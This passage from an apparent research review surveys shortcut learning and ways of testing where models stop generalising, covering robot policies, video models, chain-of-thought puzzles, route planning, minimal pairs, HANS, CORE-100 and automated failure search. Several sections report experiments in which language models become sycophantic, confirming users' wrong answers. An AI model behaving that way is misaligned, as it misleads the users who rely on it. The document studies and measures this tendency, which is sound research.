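The experiment also tested a training method intended to remove the shortcut. An added classifier predicts the task from the image features, and training adjusts those features to make its predictions fail, so the instruction becomes a more reliable guide to the task. For π0, the shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0% and crossed success rose from 0% to 48%. In the other 52% of episodes the robot did neither task, so removing the shortcut did not by itself produce the intended behaviour. SmolVLA's measured shortcut rate was already zero, yet its crossed success rose from 10% to 73%. A shortcut rate of zero therefore doesn't show that the cue is harmless. The viewpoint may have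 disrupted SmolVLA's movements without sending it to the other bowl.

A test on a physical robot varied the strength of the cue. The robot had to place a cup on the left or the right, and in training the cup's colour matched the side. In crossed trials, which paired each colour with the opposite side, SmolVLA-V1 had a shortcut rate of 17.5%. When a blue towel in the background also marked one of the tasks, its rate rose to 100%, and SmolVLA's rose from 0% to 27.5%. Each figure comes from one trained model and 40 crossed trials, but the change for SmolVLA-V1 is too large to be chance variation between trials.

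The type of cue also affects how often a model takes the shortcut. In a second simulator, where the cue was background colour, SmolVLA-VLM took the shortcut in every crossed episode. An evaluator who had tested it only on viewpoints would have badly underestimated the risk.

### Variety and overlap in robot data

The viewpoint experiment follows a set-up from Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, starts from a failure that nobody had planted. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three robot models they tested consistently tried to pick up a Coke can. The models' training data came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes. The spoon and Coke tasks come from different parts of that collection. Xing and colleagues argue that each part has little variety and the parts barely overlap, so irrelevant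 features such as the background indicate which part an episode comes from, and hence which task is likely.

They measure the link between a relevant factor u (the task, say) and an irrelevant factor v (the viewpoint) by normalised mutual information:

2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

H is entropy, a measure of how varied a factor is, and I is the information that one factor gives about the other. The result is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other. It equals 4/(C + 4) for two equally large datasets if they share no tasks or viewpoints and the factors are independent within each dataset. C is the sum, in bits, of the entropies of both factors in each dataset.

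If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is 1. If each has five equally common tasks and one viewpoint, C is about 4.64 and the link falls to 0.46. But I(u, v) is one bit in both cases, because the viewpoint still identifies the dataset with certainty. The added tasks only mean that knowing the dataset determines less of what the robot has to do. For the viewpoint to predict the dataset less reliably, the datasets have to share viewpoints.

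In simulation, Xing and colleagues varied the range of viewpoints within each dataset, the distance between the two ranges, and the number and layout of object positions. More variety and less separation generally reduced shortcut use, and the models stopped following the viewpoint before they began to succeed at the right task. More object positions did not help a model that received no language input. But when they raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten and gave each task its own viewpoint, MiniVLA's crossed success fell to zero, because the viewpoint now identified the exact task.

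In tests on a physical robot, people scored the degree of shortcut learning by watching the robot. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, lowered this score from 0.6 to 0 and raised the success rate in crossed tests from 20% to 75%. The third object also gave the model more training data, so the overlap between viewpoints may not account for the whole gain. Generating images of the existing demonstrations from the other viewpoint lowered the score to 0.15 and raised the success rate to 55%.

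*When Listening Becomes Easier* criticises earlier work for treating such failures mainly as a problem of data diversity, without explaining why models trained on the same data differ so much. The table above supports this criticism, and Xing and colleagues list the lack of work on model design among the limitations of their study. A validity range measured for one model may not hold for another, even if both learned from the same demonstrations.

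### Models trained only on users who are right

The same design can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) further trained a small language model, Gemma 2B, on problems about the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. In some examples the user asks for the solution, and in the rest the user proposes a correct answer and asks whether it is right. The cue is the user's proposal and the target is the correct answer, so a crossed case is one where the user proposes a wrong answer, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, which is 6.

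A model might confirm a user's wrong answer because it can't do the sum. Azarbal and colleagues therefore counted a confirmation as sycophantic only if the model gave the right answer when asked directly. This check serves the same purpose as the shortcut rate, since it separates following the user from failing at the problem.

Training made the model better at these problems and also more sycophantic, even though the data contained no example of agreement with a wrong answer. The sycophancy extended to other mathematics and, less strongly, to capital cities and medical advice. The effect varied widely in size between training runs, so a single run would be a poor guide to how far a model's agreement extends.

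They then added examples in which the assistant corrects a wrong user. Only corrections on divisor problems prevented sycophancy on those problems; corrections about capital cities did not. A developer who adds a few corrections on one subject and tests only on that subject could therefore wrongly conclude that the problem is gone.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) repeats the experiment with small changes and includes one of the training examples. In it, the assistant's reply opens with "Excellent work!" before going through the calculation. A model trained on such replies learns to give its verdict before it has done the working. No user in the training data is ever wrong, so the model can also learn to confirm every proposal without checking it. The experiment shows that this training causes sycophancy, but the order of the reply and the absence of wrong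 users could each be partly responsible. Users were right in 100% of the training examples, and varying that share would show how the sycophancy depends on it.

Wichers and colleagues tested whether an instruction in the training prompts could prevent the effect. They added a sentence stating that the user's solution was correct, and left it out at test time. Most such sentences reduced sycophancy, while unrelated ones such as "Answer in English" did little. They argue that when the prompt already asks for a behaviour, training pushes the model less to learn it as a general habit. But the method is sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

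They also planted a simpler cue in restaurant reviews. In training, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed the relationship. An instruction that described the correlation during training prevented most of the resulting loss in accuracy, but a developer has to know the cue to write such an instruction.

### Video models and a cue that nobody chose

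In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) studied an intermediate case, where the experimenters control the training data but do not choose the cue. After discarding every question that the original model answered correctly from the text alone three times in a row, they trained models to answer multiple-choice questions about short videos of actions. They measured the shortcut by removing the video and seeing how often the models still answered correctly.

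The filter did not prevent the shortcut. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The training questions come from Something-Something v2, and Perception Test has different videos and differently written questions.

| Test | Stage | Accuracy with video | Accuracy from text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | Before training | 49.1% | 19.3% |
| Something-Something v2 | After training | 89.6% | 49.8% |
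| Perception Test | Before training | 61.1% | 21.3% |
| Perception Test | After training | 61.1% | 38.3% |

Shin and colleagues trained seven models, and text-only accuracy on the training source rose by at least 20 percentage points in all of them. Accuracy was already far above chance with 1,000 training questions and grew with more data. Shuffling the order of the options left the rise almost unchanged, so the position of the right answer was not the cue. Shin and colleagues conclude that the cue is in the wording of the options, but they don't identify it.

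The filter exaggerates the increase. It removes questions that the original model happens to get right, which pushes that model's text-only score below chance on the remaining questions. A trained model that only guessed differently would score higher. Perception Test questions have three options, so guessing gives about 33%. Much of the rise from 21.3% to 38.3% could therefore come from this effect.

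The comparison with a second training method is better evidence that the shortcut does harm. Shin and colleagues recorded the model's activations on text without video, found the directions along which they mostly lie, and blocked training from changing how the model responds along those directions. On the training source, accuracy with video was 89.2%, almost the same as with ordinary training, while the rise in text-only accuracy shrank from 30.5 points to 6.0. On Perception Test, accuracy with video was 64.3%, compared with 61.1% after ordinary training, so the shortcut appears to lower accuracy by about three points under the new conditions. Blocking the same number of random directions made almost no difference.

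### Reasoning steps on fully known data

Some experimenters control all of a model's training data, then test the model on problems that differ from that data by chosen amounts. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, did this for chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They trained language models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write both the intermediate string and the final one.

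The table gives the share of responses that matched the correct text exactly, and the BLEU score, which measures overlap with the correct text on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test problems | Fully correct | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Same pairs of operations as in training | 100% | 1.00 |
| A new pair made of familiar operations | 0.01% | 0.69 |
| A pair with one familiar and one new operation | 0% | 0.45 |
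| A pair with only new operations | 0% | 0.29 |

The share of fully correct responses drops to almost zero at the first step, so it shows where the failure begins but not how it progresses. BLEU falls gradually because the responses still resemble the right text even when almost none are fully correct.

The models could also get the steps right and the answer wrong, or the reverse. When tested on the letter move applied twice, after training on the other three pairs of operations, they wrote the correct steps every time but almost never the correct final answer. When trained on the two operations in one order and tested on them in the other, they got every final answer right, because the order doesn't affect the result, but every chain of steps wrong. Checking only the final answers would have missed this second failure.

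Zhao and colleagues argue that reasoning works near the training data and weakens with distance from it. They report similar fragility when they changed the length of the text or of the reasoning, and when they changed the format of the question. Their theoretical support is a bound on the average loss in the test:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more training data.

B is the largest possible loss and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test data, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the bound is at least B, which the loss can't exceed by definition. The problems with new operations don't overlap with the training data, so Δ is 1 and the theorem doesn't narrow the range of possible losses on them. An upper bound also can't show that a model will fail, because it only limits how large the loss could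 be.

Small models trained on letter puzzles may reveal little about general-purpose language models. Zhao and colleagues report that the pattern holds in existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but size is not the only difference. Three pairs of operations are very few from which to learn that operations can be combined freely, while a general-purpose model has seen a great many procedures in its training. Nobody outside the developer can easily tell which combinations are new to it. The models also quickly learned an unseen pair when it made up about 0.015% of the examples in further training, so the boundary was easy to move.

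### Route planning with detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained models to give turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, then tested them with forced detours. At each turn, with a set probability, the researchers replaced the model's choice with a different legal turn, and the model had to continue from there. The table gives the share of routes that were valid when the replacement turns were chosen at random.

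| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The ordinary test can't distinguish the two models, but adding a 10% chance of a detour at each turn clearly does. Shortest-path training data includes very few examples of a taxi off the best route, while random-walk data includes many. When the detours instead forced the legal turn that the model rated least likely, the random-walk model's share of valid routes fell to 51% at a 75% chance of a detour per turn.

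Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the models' outputs. Even the random-walk model's map contained many impossible streets, and they concluded that the model was far from recovering the true map. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reuses the benchmark because it exposes failures that are hard to detect by checking only the next turn.

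In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute that conclusion. They found an accurate representation of the intersections and most of the streets in the random-walk model's activations. They argue that the model usually fails because it stops representing its position on the map accurately. This happens mainly when it has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from the destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of cases under training conditions and 5.4% in the test that Vafa and colleagues used to reconstruct the map. Forced detours also create these situations. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the model's internal signal for its position, it made far fewer illegal moves.

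The detour results stand, but their explanation is disputed, and the explanation affects where an evaluator should look next. If the map were wrong, failures should cluster at particular streets, whereas a model that loses its position should fail on long routes far from the destination, wherever they are. Beckmann and colleagues' detailed analysis covers the random-walk model, which handles all but the most frequent detours well, so it does not by itself explain why the model trained on shortest paths collapses so early.

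### Whether natural shortcuts behave like planted ones

Experiments with planted shortcuts show that a correlation can cause a failure in a given kind of model, and how strong the correlation has to be. Shortcuts that arise in ordinary training may not behave the same way, and sycophancy gives some reason to doubt that they do.

Language models were already sycophantic before researchers planted the tendency in them. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes models that rejected wrong sums close to 100% of the time but tended to accept them once the user did. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), performance on probability questions fell by an average of 11% when the user suggested a wrong answer without a justification, and by 34% when the user added the most damaging kind of justification. If researchers plant sycophancy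 by training a model on suggestions that have no justifications, they can't use that model to study how justifications change the effect.

Planted and natural sycophancy can also respond differently to the same treatment. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) planted the divisor version in several models, then applied consistency training, which rewards a model for giving similar outputs to related inputs. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs, although earlier work had found that two of the same methods reduce it in ordinary models. Africa and Mani's explanation is that their models were already sycophantic and so produced sycophantic text for the training to reinforce. That explanation is incomplete, because the neutral prompt they give as an example contains no proposal for the model to agree with. Whatever the cause, a developer who relied on the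 planted models would have expected consistency training to do harm in ordinary models, where two of the methods had helped.

The results also depended on the kind of planted shortcut and the starting model. The same training reduced the models' reliance on the restaurant-review cue in only half of the runs. In Llama models, consistency training raised planted sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions but hardly changed it in those already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani left out runs in which the planting had failed, so their results describe models that had readily learned the bad behaviour.

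Natural shortcuts are harder to cross with the target property because nobody has a list of the cues. Xing and colleagues showed that robot models confuse the spoon task with the Coke task, but could not identify which features the models relied on. An evaluator can sometimes avoid this problem by changing the input in a way that provably preserves the right answer. Tanaka and colleagues did this with stretched functions, so any loss of accuracy on them had to come from the models' reliance on irrelevant information that nobody had planted. A model that received only the order of the values kept an R² of 0.66 on those functions. Few target properties allow such a proof. For a photograph of a cow or an answer to a medical question, people have to judge whether an edit has changed the right answer.

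## Behavioural tests on finished models

An evaluator who receives a finished model usually doesn't know which cues it relies on, and often can't see its training data. She can only choose inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. If she suspects a particular shortcut, she can write inputs for which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. Otherwise, she can have a program search for failures and then look for what they have in common.

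### Changing one thing at a time

A minimal pair consists of two inputs that differ in one respect. Given an image of a cow on grass, an evaluator can replace the cow with a camel, which changes the target property and keeps the cue, or replace the grass with sand, which changes the cue and keeps the target property. A correct model changes its answer only in the first case, and a model that follows the background changes it only in the second.

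*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) extends the idea from pairs to larger groups. A contrast set is a sample of inputs close to a chosen input, each with its correct label. A model is consistent on the set only if it labels every member correctly. If the members have different labels but share a cue, a model that follows the cue is never consistent, even though it may label half of them correctly.

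*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 minimal pairs in which one sentence is acceptable and the other isn't. A language model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Most of these sentences use common words, so a model might pass because the wording is familiar. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) therefore rebuilds the pairs with increasingly rare words while keeping the grammatical contrast. Performance declines most clearly where the contrast depends on facts about particular words, such as which objects a verb can take.

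### A test set built to defeat a suspected rule

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a well-known test for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). They suspected that models answer "implied" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. In MNLI, a standard training set, this rule is right in 2,158 cases and wrong in 261. In 133 of those 261, only the premise contains a negation, which a model could treat as a separate cue.

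Their test set, HANS, covers this rule and two narrower versions of it.

| The rule answers "implied" if the hypothesis is | Example where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|
| Made up of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" |
| An unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" |
| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" |

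For each rule, McCoy and his co-authors wrote five sentence templates where it works and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. They tested four models that did well on MNLI's own test set, including BERT. The models almost always answered correctly where the rules work. Where the rules fail, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy that far below chance means the models systematically gave the answer the rule predicts.

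These scores could also come from a model that defaults to "implied" for unfamiliar sentences, because in every HANS example all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. An evaluator could check this by adding examples from similar templates in which one word of the hypothesis is missing from the premise.

Failure rates also varied within each rule. BERT scored 39% on examples that paired a premise like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. An average over all the word-overlap examples would have hidden this difference, which matters for describing where the model fails.

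### Paired tests of language models

In February 2026 a question about a car wash spread on social media. The user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many language models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. The cue is the short distance, and the target property is which option achieves the goal.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a correct answer doesn't show why the model chose it. A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it treats driving as the safe answer to such questions. To tell these apart, they change the question so that the car is no longer needed, for example by having the user go to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that understood the original question should now answer "walk".

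Their benchmark, CORE-100, contains 100 scenarios in two versions that differ by a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp. Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the more demanding option when the constraint applies, and p_R the same probability when it doesn't. Selectivity is

S = p_A − p_R.

It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for any model that ignores the constraint, whichever option it prefers. An ordinary test includes only questions where the constraint applies, so it reports p_A. Accuracy over both versions is (p_A + 1 − p_R)/2. Subtracting this from p_A gives

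½ · [p_R − (1 − p_A)].

The ordinary test therefore makes a model look better than it is exactly when the model applies absent constraints more often than it misses real ones. All ten models in the study did this. The table shows results for six of them and for the human raters who validated the scenarios.

| Model | Demanding option, constraint present (p_A) | Demanding option, constraint absent (p_R) | Selectivity (95% interval) |
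|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 (0.82 to 0.92) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 (0.74 to 0.89) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 (0.56 to 0.71) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.70) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 (0.31 to 0.51) |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so it ranks first on an ordinary test, but it ranks fourth of the ten on the paired score. The raters' score is somewhat optimistic because their agreement was also used to select the benchmark's scenarios.

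Paired scoring can also change whether an attempted fix appears to work. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on HOB, an earlier and broader test from the same study, but lowered its selectivity on CORE-100 by 0.04. A prompt that mainly made the model more cautious would have this effect. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) likewise argues that a right answer on HOB could reflect either the constraint or a cautious default. HOB is still useful for finding where failures are concentrated. Across 14 models, average accuracy was 84.2% on questions with a constraint, but only 61.5% when the constraint required an object to be at the destination.

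*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) applies a similar design to trust. Two sources disagree, and the test swaps their track records but leaves their current claims unchanged. A model that takes reliability into account should tend to switch sides, while one that responds only to the wording of the claims should tend not to.

### From a test to a boundary

A paired test shows whether a model follows a cue at the one strength the evaluator chose. To find a boundary, the evaluator varies the input along one axis and records where the model's answers change.

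Li and his co-authors did this for the car wash with seven open models, at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Their score is the log of the probability of "walk" minus the log of the probability of "drive", so a positive score favours walking. Six of the models preferred walking at 100 metres, and their scores crossed zero at distances ranging from 200 metres to 3 kilometres. Since driving is right at every distance, each model fails at every distance below its crossing point.

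They also ran a control in which the user is going to a coffee shop and doesn't need the car. The two curves had much the same shape, with the car-wash curve lower by a roughly constant amount:

car-wash score at distance d ≈ coffee-shop score at distance d + δ, where δ is negative.

The crossing point is therefore the distance at which the model's ordinary preference for walking is as large as the shift. If the constraint determined the answer, the car-wash curve would be flat and below zero at every distance. No model showed this pattern. GPT-OSS-120B answered "drive" at every distance, but only because its ordinary preference for walking was weak. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was +0.9, and the need for the car shifted its scores by −2.5. The same model had the lowest accuracy on HOB, at 70.6%, so its success with the car wash was a poor guide to its performance on other constraints.

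When each output is either right or wrong, the evaluator can fit a curve to accuracy instead. In an example with invented numbers, she tests a cow classifier on 500 different photographs of cows on sand, sorted into five groups by how much of the frame the cow fills.

| Share of the frame filled by the cow | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 12 |
| 10% | 27 |
| 20% | 50 |
| 40% | 73 |
| 80% | 88 |

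She fits a logistic curve, which assumes that the log-odds of a right answer change in a straight line:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·x.

Here p is accuracy and x is the number of doublings from a 20% share of the frame, so x runs from −2 to 2. The best fit has a = 0 and b close to 1. She tolerates 20% error, so she looks for the point where p is 0.8. The log-odds there are log 4, or 1.39, which gives x ≈ 1.39 and a share of about 52%. The standard errors of a and b give a 95% interval from 42% to 66% for that share. She can report that the classifier reaches 80% accuracy on cows on sand once the animal fills about 52% of the frame.

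That interval reflects only the limited number of photographs. If she had produced all five sizes from the same 100 cows, the results would not be independent, and she would need to resample whole cows to estimate the uncertainty. She also needs a control, because small cows may be hard to recognise on any background. The control could use a plain grey background, but not grass, where the shortcut gives the right answer.

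Accuracy sometimes stays above the threshold across the whole tested range. *MWE-ECL* (2026) tests whether distant context can override the usual reading of a phrase, and adds cues that favour the wrong reading. DeepSeek V4 Flash interpreted 87.3% of cases correctly with 4 misleading cues and 86.7% with 16. An evaluator with an 80% threshold should report that she found no boundary up to 16 cues, rather than extrapolate the curve to estimate one.

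Generalising from variations on a single input is also risky. In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) had a language model write variations on one problem, then compared the success rate on them with the rate on other problems of the same kind. Yang describes the two rates as close, but in mathematics they averaged 46.7% on the variations and 65.0% on the other problems, and in economics they were 100% and 40%. The groups were small, so some of the gap may be chance, but the results give little reason to treat variations on one problem as typical of its whole class.

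### Searching broadly and locally

Evaluators have to suspect a shortcut before they can design a test for it. Automated search needs only a way to generate inputs and check answers, although evaluators with access to a model's activations can use them to guide the search.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, developed a search that alternates between looking for new kinds of failure and exploring those it has found. It works as follows:

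1. The program tests the model on questions from an existing benchmark and collects some initial failures.
2. It chooses between a broad search, which writes questions on topics it has barely covered, and a local one, which changes details of an earlier question.
3. A second language model writes the new question. It can run code and search the web to establish the right answer.
4. The program tests the model, records whether it failed, and updates the failure rates that guide the next choice.
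5. When the budget runs out, the program groups the failures and describes each group.

The choices in step 2 and within each search use the score

p̂ + β · √(log N / n),

where p̂ is the share of an option's earlier tests that produced failures, n is the number of those tests, N is the number of tests across all the options at that point, and β controls how much the search favours unexplored options. Suppose β is 1 and there are two options, one with 10 failures in 20 tests and one with none in 2. Their scores are about 0.89 and 1.24, so the program tries the second one next, because two tests are too few to dismiss it.

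In the grouping step, a language model describes each error. The program then clusters the failures by both question and error description, so that the groups reflect how the tested model failed as well as the topic. For each group, it selects a few central failures and a few at the edge, and pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. A language model uses these examples to write a description of the failure mode. Without the correct answers, the description could easily be too broad.

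Huang and his co-authors ran the search on 12 models, with a budget of 100 new questions per model for each of five benchmarks. Error rates on the generated questions ranged from 31% for GPT-oss-20b on one benchmark to 90% for Llama-3.1-8b on another. For Llama-3.1-8b, failures from the original benchmarks formed 4 groups, and failures from the search formed 19. Each set had about 240 grouped failures, so the search didn't find more groups simply by collecting more failures. Across five models, 31.7% to 50.5% of failures fitted no group.

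A group of failures is a hypothesis about a failure region, and it needs its own test. Huang and his co-authors offer a theoretical argument that local search can confirm a failure mode. If each variation on a failed question has at least a probability p of failing, then n independent variations produce at least one more failure with probability at least

1 − (1 − p)^n.

One more failure is weak evidence for a suspected failure mode. A model that fails 40% of all generated questions has a 99.4% chance of failing at least one of ten unrelated ones. To confirm a failure mode, an evaluator should write new questions from its description and check that the model fails them much more often than similar questions that don't fit the description.

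### Training a model to ask hard questions

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. Their questioner looks at a photograph and writes questions about it. The model under test answers them, and a third model judges both the questions and the answers. Only the questioner changes during training. In simplified form, its reward for a question is

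R = D · V · (1 − C) − (1 − V).

V is 1 if the question is valid and 0 otherwise, C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and D measures how much the question differs from earlier ones. So the questioner receives a reward only for a valid question that the model gets wrong, and the reward is larger if the question is unlike earlier ones. It receives a penalty for an invalid question.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, on 1,000 photographs. ConMe was the strongest method without reinforcement learning. The variety score measures how evenly the questions are spread over different opening words.

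| Questioner | Valid questions answered wrongly | Variety of openings | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2% | 0.30 | 109 |
| ConMe | 39.9% | 0.30 | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning, full reward | 47.6% | 0.53 | 126 |
| Reinforcement learning, no reward for variety | 66.7% | 0.16 | 108 |

The search in the last row has the highest failure rate but is not the best. Without a reward for variety, the questioner kept reusing a few templates, such as questions that begin "How many", so it found the same weakness over and over.

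Training a questioner against several models can also show which weaknesses shrink as models get larger. On questions that required spotting fine-grained differences, the 3-billion-parameter model failed 58.2% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 12.2%. On questions that required reading signs, the rates were 57.5% and 49.9%. These categories describe what a question requires and don't identify the cue that led to the wrong answer. If a model miscounts the chairs in a photograph because it defaults to four around a table, the search would record only a counting failure. The evaluator would still need a crossed test, with three or five chairs, to identify the shortcut.

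### Retesting what the search found

A search that picks the worst results from many noisy measurements will pick some that were just unlucky. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called BasinLens. World models predict what will happen after an action, and robots can use them for planning. BasinLens searches for starting conditions or actions that the simulated environment allows but for which a world model's predictions are poor.

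BasinLens fits a statistical model to the inputs it has tested, then uses it to estimate the prediction error on each untested input and the uncertainty of that estimate. The search favours inputs where the estimated error or its uncertainty is high. It also takes the worst inputs found so far and changes one part at a time, such as the robot's starting position. Each change must produce an input that the environment allows.

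Once the search ends, its list of failures is fixed and each failure is retested in two ways. The first retest runs the same inputs with new random seeds to check whether the failures recur or were due to chance. The second changes one part of each input to the next allowed value, also with new seeds, to check whether the failures are isolated or extend to nearby inputs.

The main experiment used PushT, a simulated task of pushing a block to a goal, with 12,016 possible inputs. With 64 tests per run, BasinLens found an input whose error exceeded a fixed threshold in 54.7% of runs, compared with 40.6% for GP-UCB, a standard optimisation method, and 10.9% for random search. The advantage over GP-UCB on this measure could be chance (p = 0.061), but the worst failures BasinLens found were more severe on average than GP-UCB's (p = 0.0027). In four studies with Atari games, random search or a standard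 method did best, so the more elaborate search isn't always worth the effort.

Inputs that BasinLens selected had a mean error score of 1.311 when retested on new seeds, compared with 1.186 for the environment's default starting condition, so the failures recurred but were not much worse than the default. The evidence for regions of high error is stronger. In a separate set of 3,510 inputs, the neighbourhoods of the eight worst inputs had a mean score of 1.252, compared with 0.546 for those of randomly chosen inputs.

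### What the counts show

Suppose an evaluator tests n inputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np) when p is small, the bound is about −log(0.05)/n, or roughly 3/n. Finding no failures in 300 inputs therefore gives an upper bound of about 1%.

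The bound applies only to the source she randomly sampled the inputs from. If a model got all 1,000 examples from one HANS template right, its failure rate on that template would be below about 0.3%, but this would be little evidence about other sentence constructions. If she wanted to generalise to those from five templates, the relevant n would be 5. Even if the templates were a random sample, a perfect score on all five would only give an upper bound of about 45%.

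Failures found by search don't show how common failure is, because the search is designed to find them. In Huang and his co-authors' results, GPT-5.2 had an average error rate of 29% when it wrote the questions itself, 32% when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote them, and 46% when Llama 3.3 70B did, so the rate depends on the search as well as the model. Shi and his co-authors state that their results don't estimate how often failures would occur in use.

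An evaluator can combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a search finds a region where a fresh random sample of inputs fails 90% of the time. She then samples inputs from actual use and finds that one in 1,000 falls in the region, so it accounts for failures on 0.09% of inputs. A random test of 300 inputs would have a 76% chance of including none of these failures. The search was therefore needed to find the region, and the random samples were needed to measure how often it causes failures. A search that finds nothing doesn't give a 3/n bound either, because its trials are neither independent nor random.

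### Whether the altered inputs are fair

Critics can object that failures on edited or generated inputs don't count because the inputs are unnatural or mislabelled. Researchers have to answer this objection separately for each test.

McCoy and his co-authors chose nouns and verbs that were plausible in any combination, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd. When an example depended on a particular use of a verb, they chose only verbs that occurred at least 50 times in that use in the training data, to rule out unfamiliar verbs as the reason for a model's failure.

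For CORE-100, five people judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios. A scenario entered the benchmark only if at least four agreed on the right option in each version and two more people confirmed that only the intended fact had changed. The raters also scored how natural the text was. HOB did not require paired versions to differ only in the intended fact, and only 4 of 100 pairs that the team later checked were close enough to count as minimal. When HOB's automated grader was given the constraint, it marked nearly every correct answer to the constraint-free versions as wrong.

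Generated questions need even more care, because a search for failures can pick up errors in the test as well as errors in the model. Human checks of ProbeLLM found that 93.6% of its questions had correct reference answers. At an error rate of 31%, the other 6.4% would make up about a fifth of the failures if the model "failed" all of them. For the trained questioner, human judgements agreed with the automated ones on validity for 80% of questions and on whether the answer was wrong for 75%. Its broad comparisons between methods may still hold despite that much noise, but an evaluator should have people check individual failures before drawing conclusions from them. BasinLens avoids the labelling problem because the simulator provides the true outcome.

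Using language models to check minimal pairs introduces a further bias, because it makes the benchmark easier for language models. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports this effect based on two collections with published human judgements. It probably occurs because a validating model tends to reject the pairs it gets wrong, and other language models often get the same pairs wrong.

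Even a natural, correctly labelled pair may not isolate the property it is meant to test. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reports that models give lower probabilities to ungrammatical sentences, but also to nonsensical ones and to correct ones that are merely odd. If a pair changes only the grammar, a model can pass it by responding to oddness in general. CORE-100 includes a control for a similar problem. One version of a scenario involving a couch adds that it is too heavy to carry, and another adds an equally long remark about its grey cover. If both additions changed a model's answer equally, the change would be due to the extra clause, not the information about weight.

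## Studies of internal mechanisms

Behavioural tests find where a model's learned rule stops working by trying inputs on both sides of that boundary. An evaluator who could read the rule from the network itself might predict the boundary before having any test inputs from beyond it. Arithmetic is a good place to try this because the right answers are known and researchers have described, almost neuron by neuron, how some language models reach them.

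### Arithmetic by many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Most of their results concern Llama3-8B, which treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single unit of text, so it has to produce 158 in one step rather than digit by digit.

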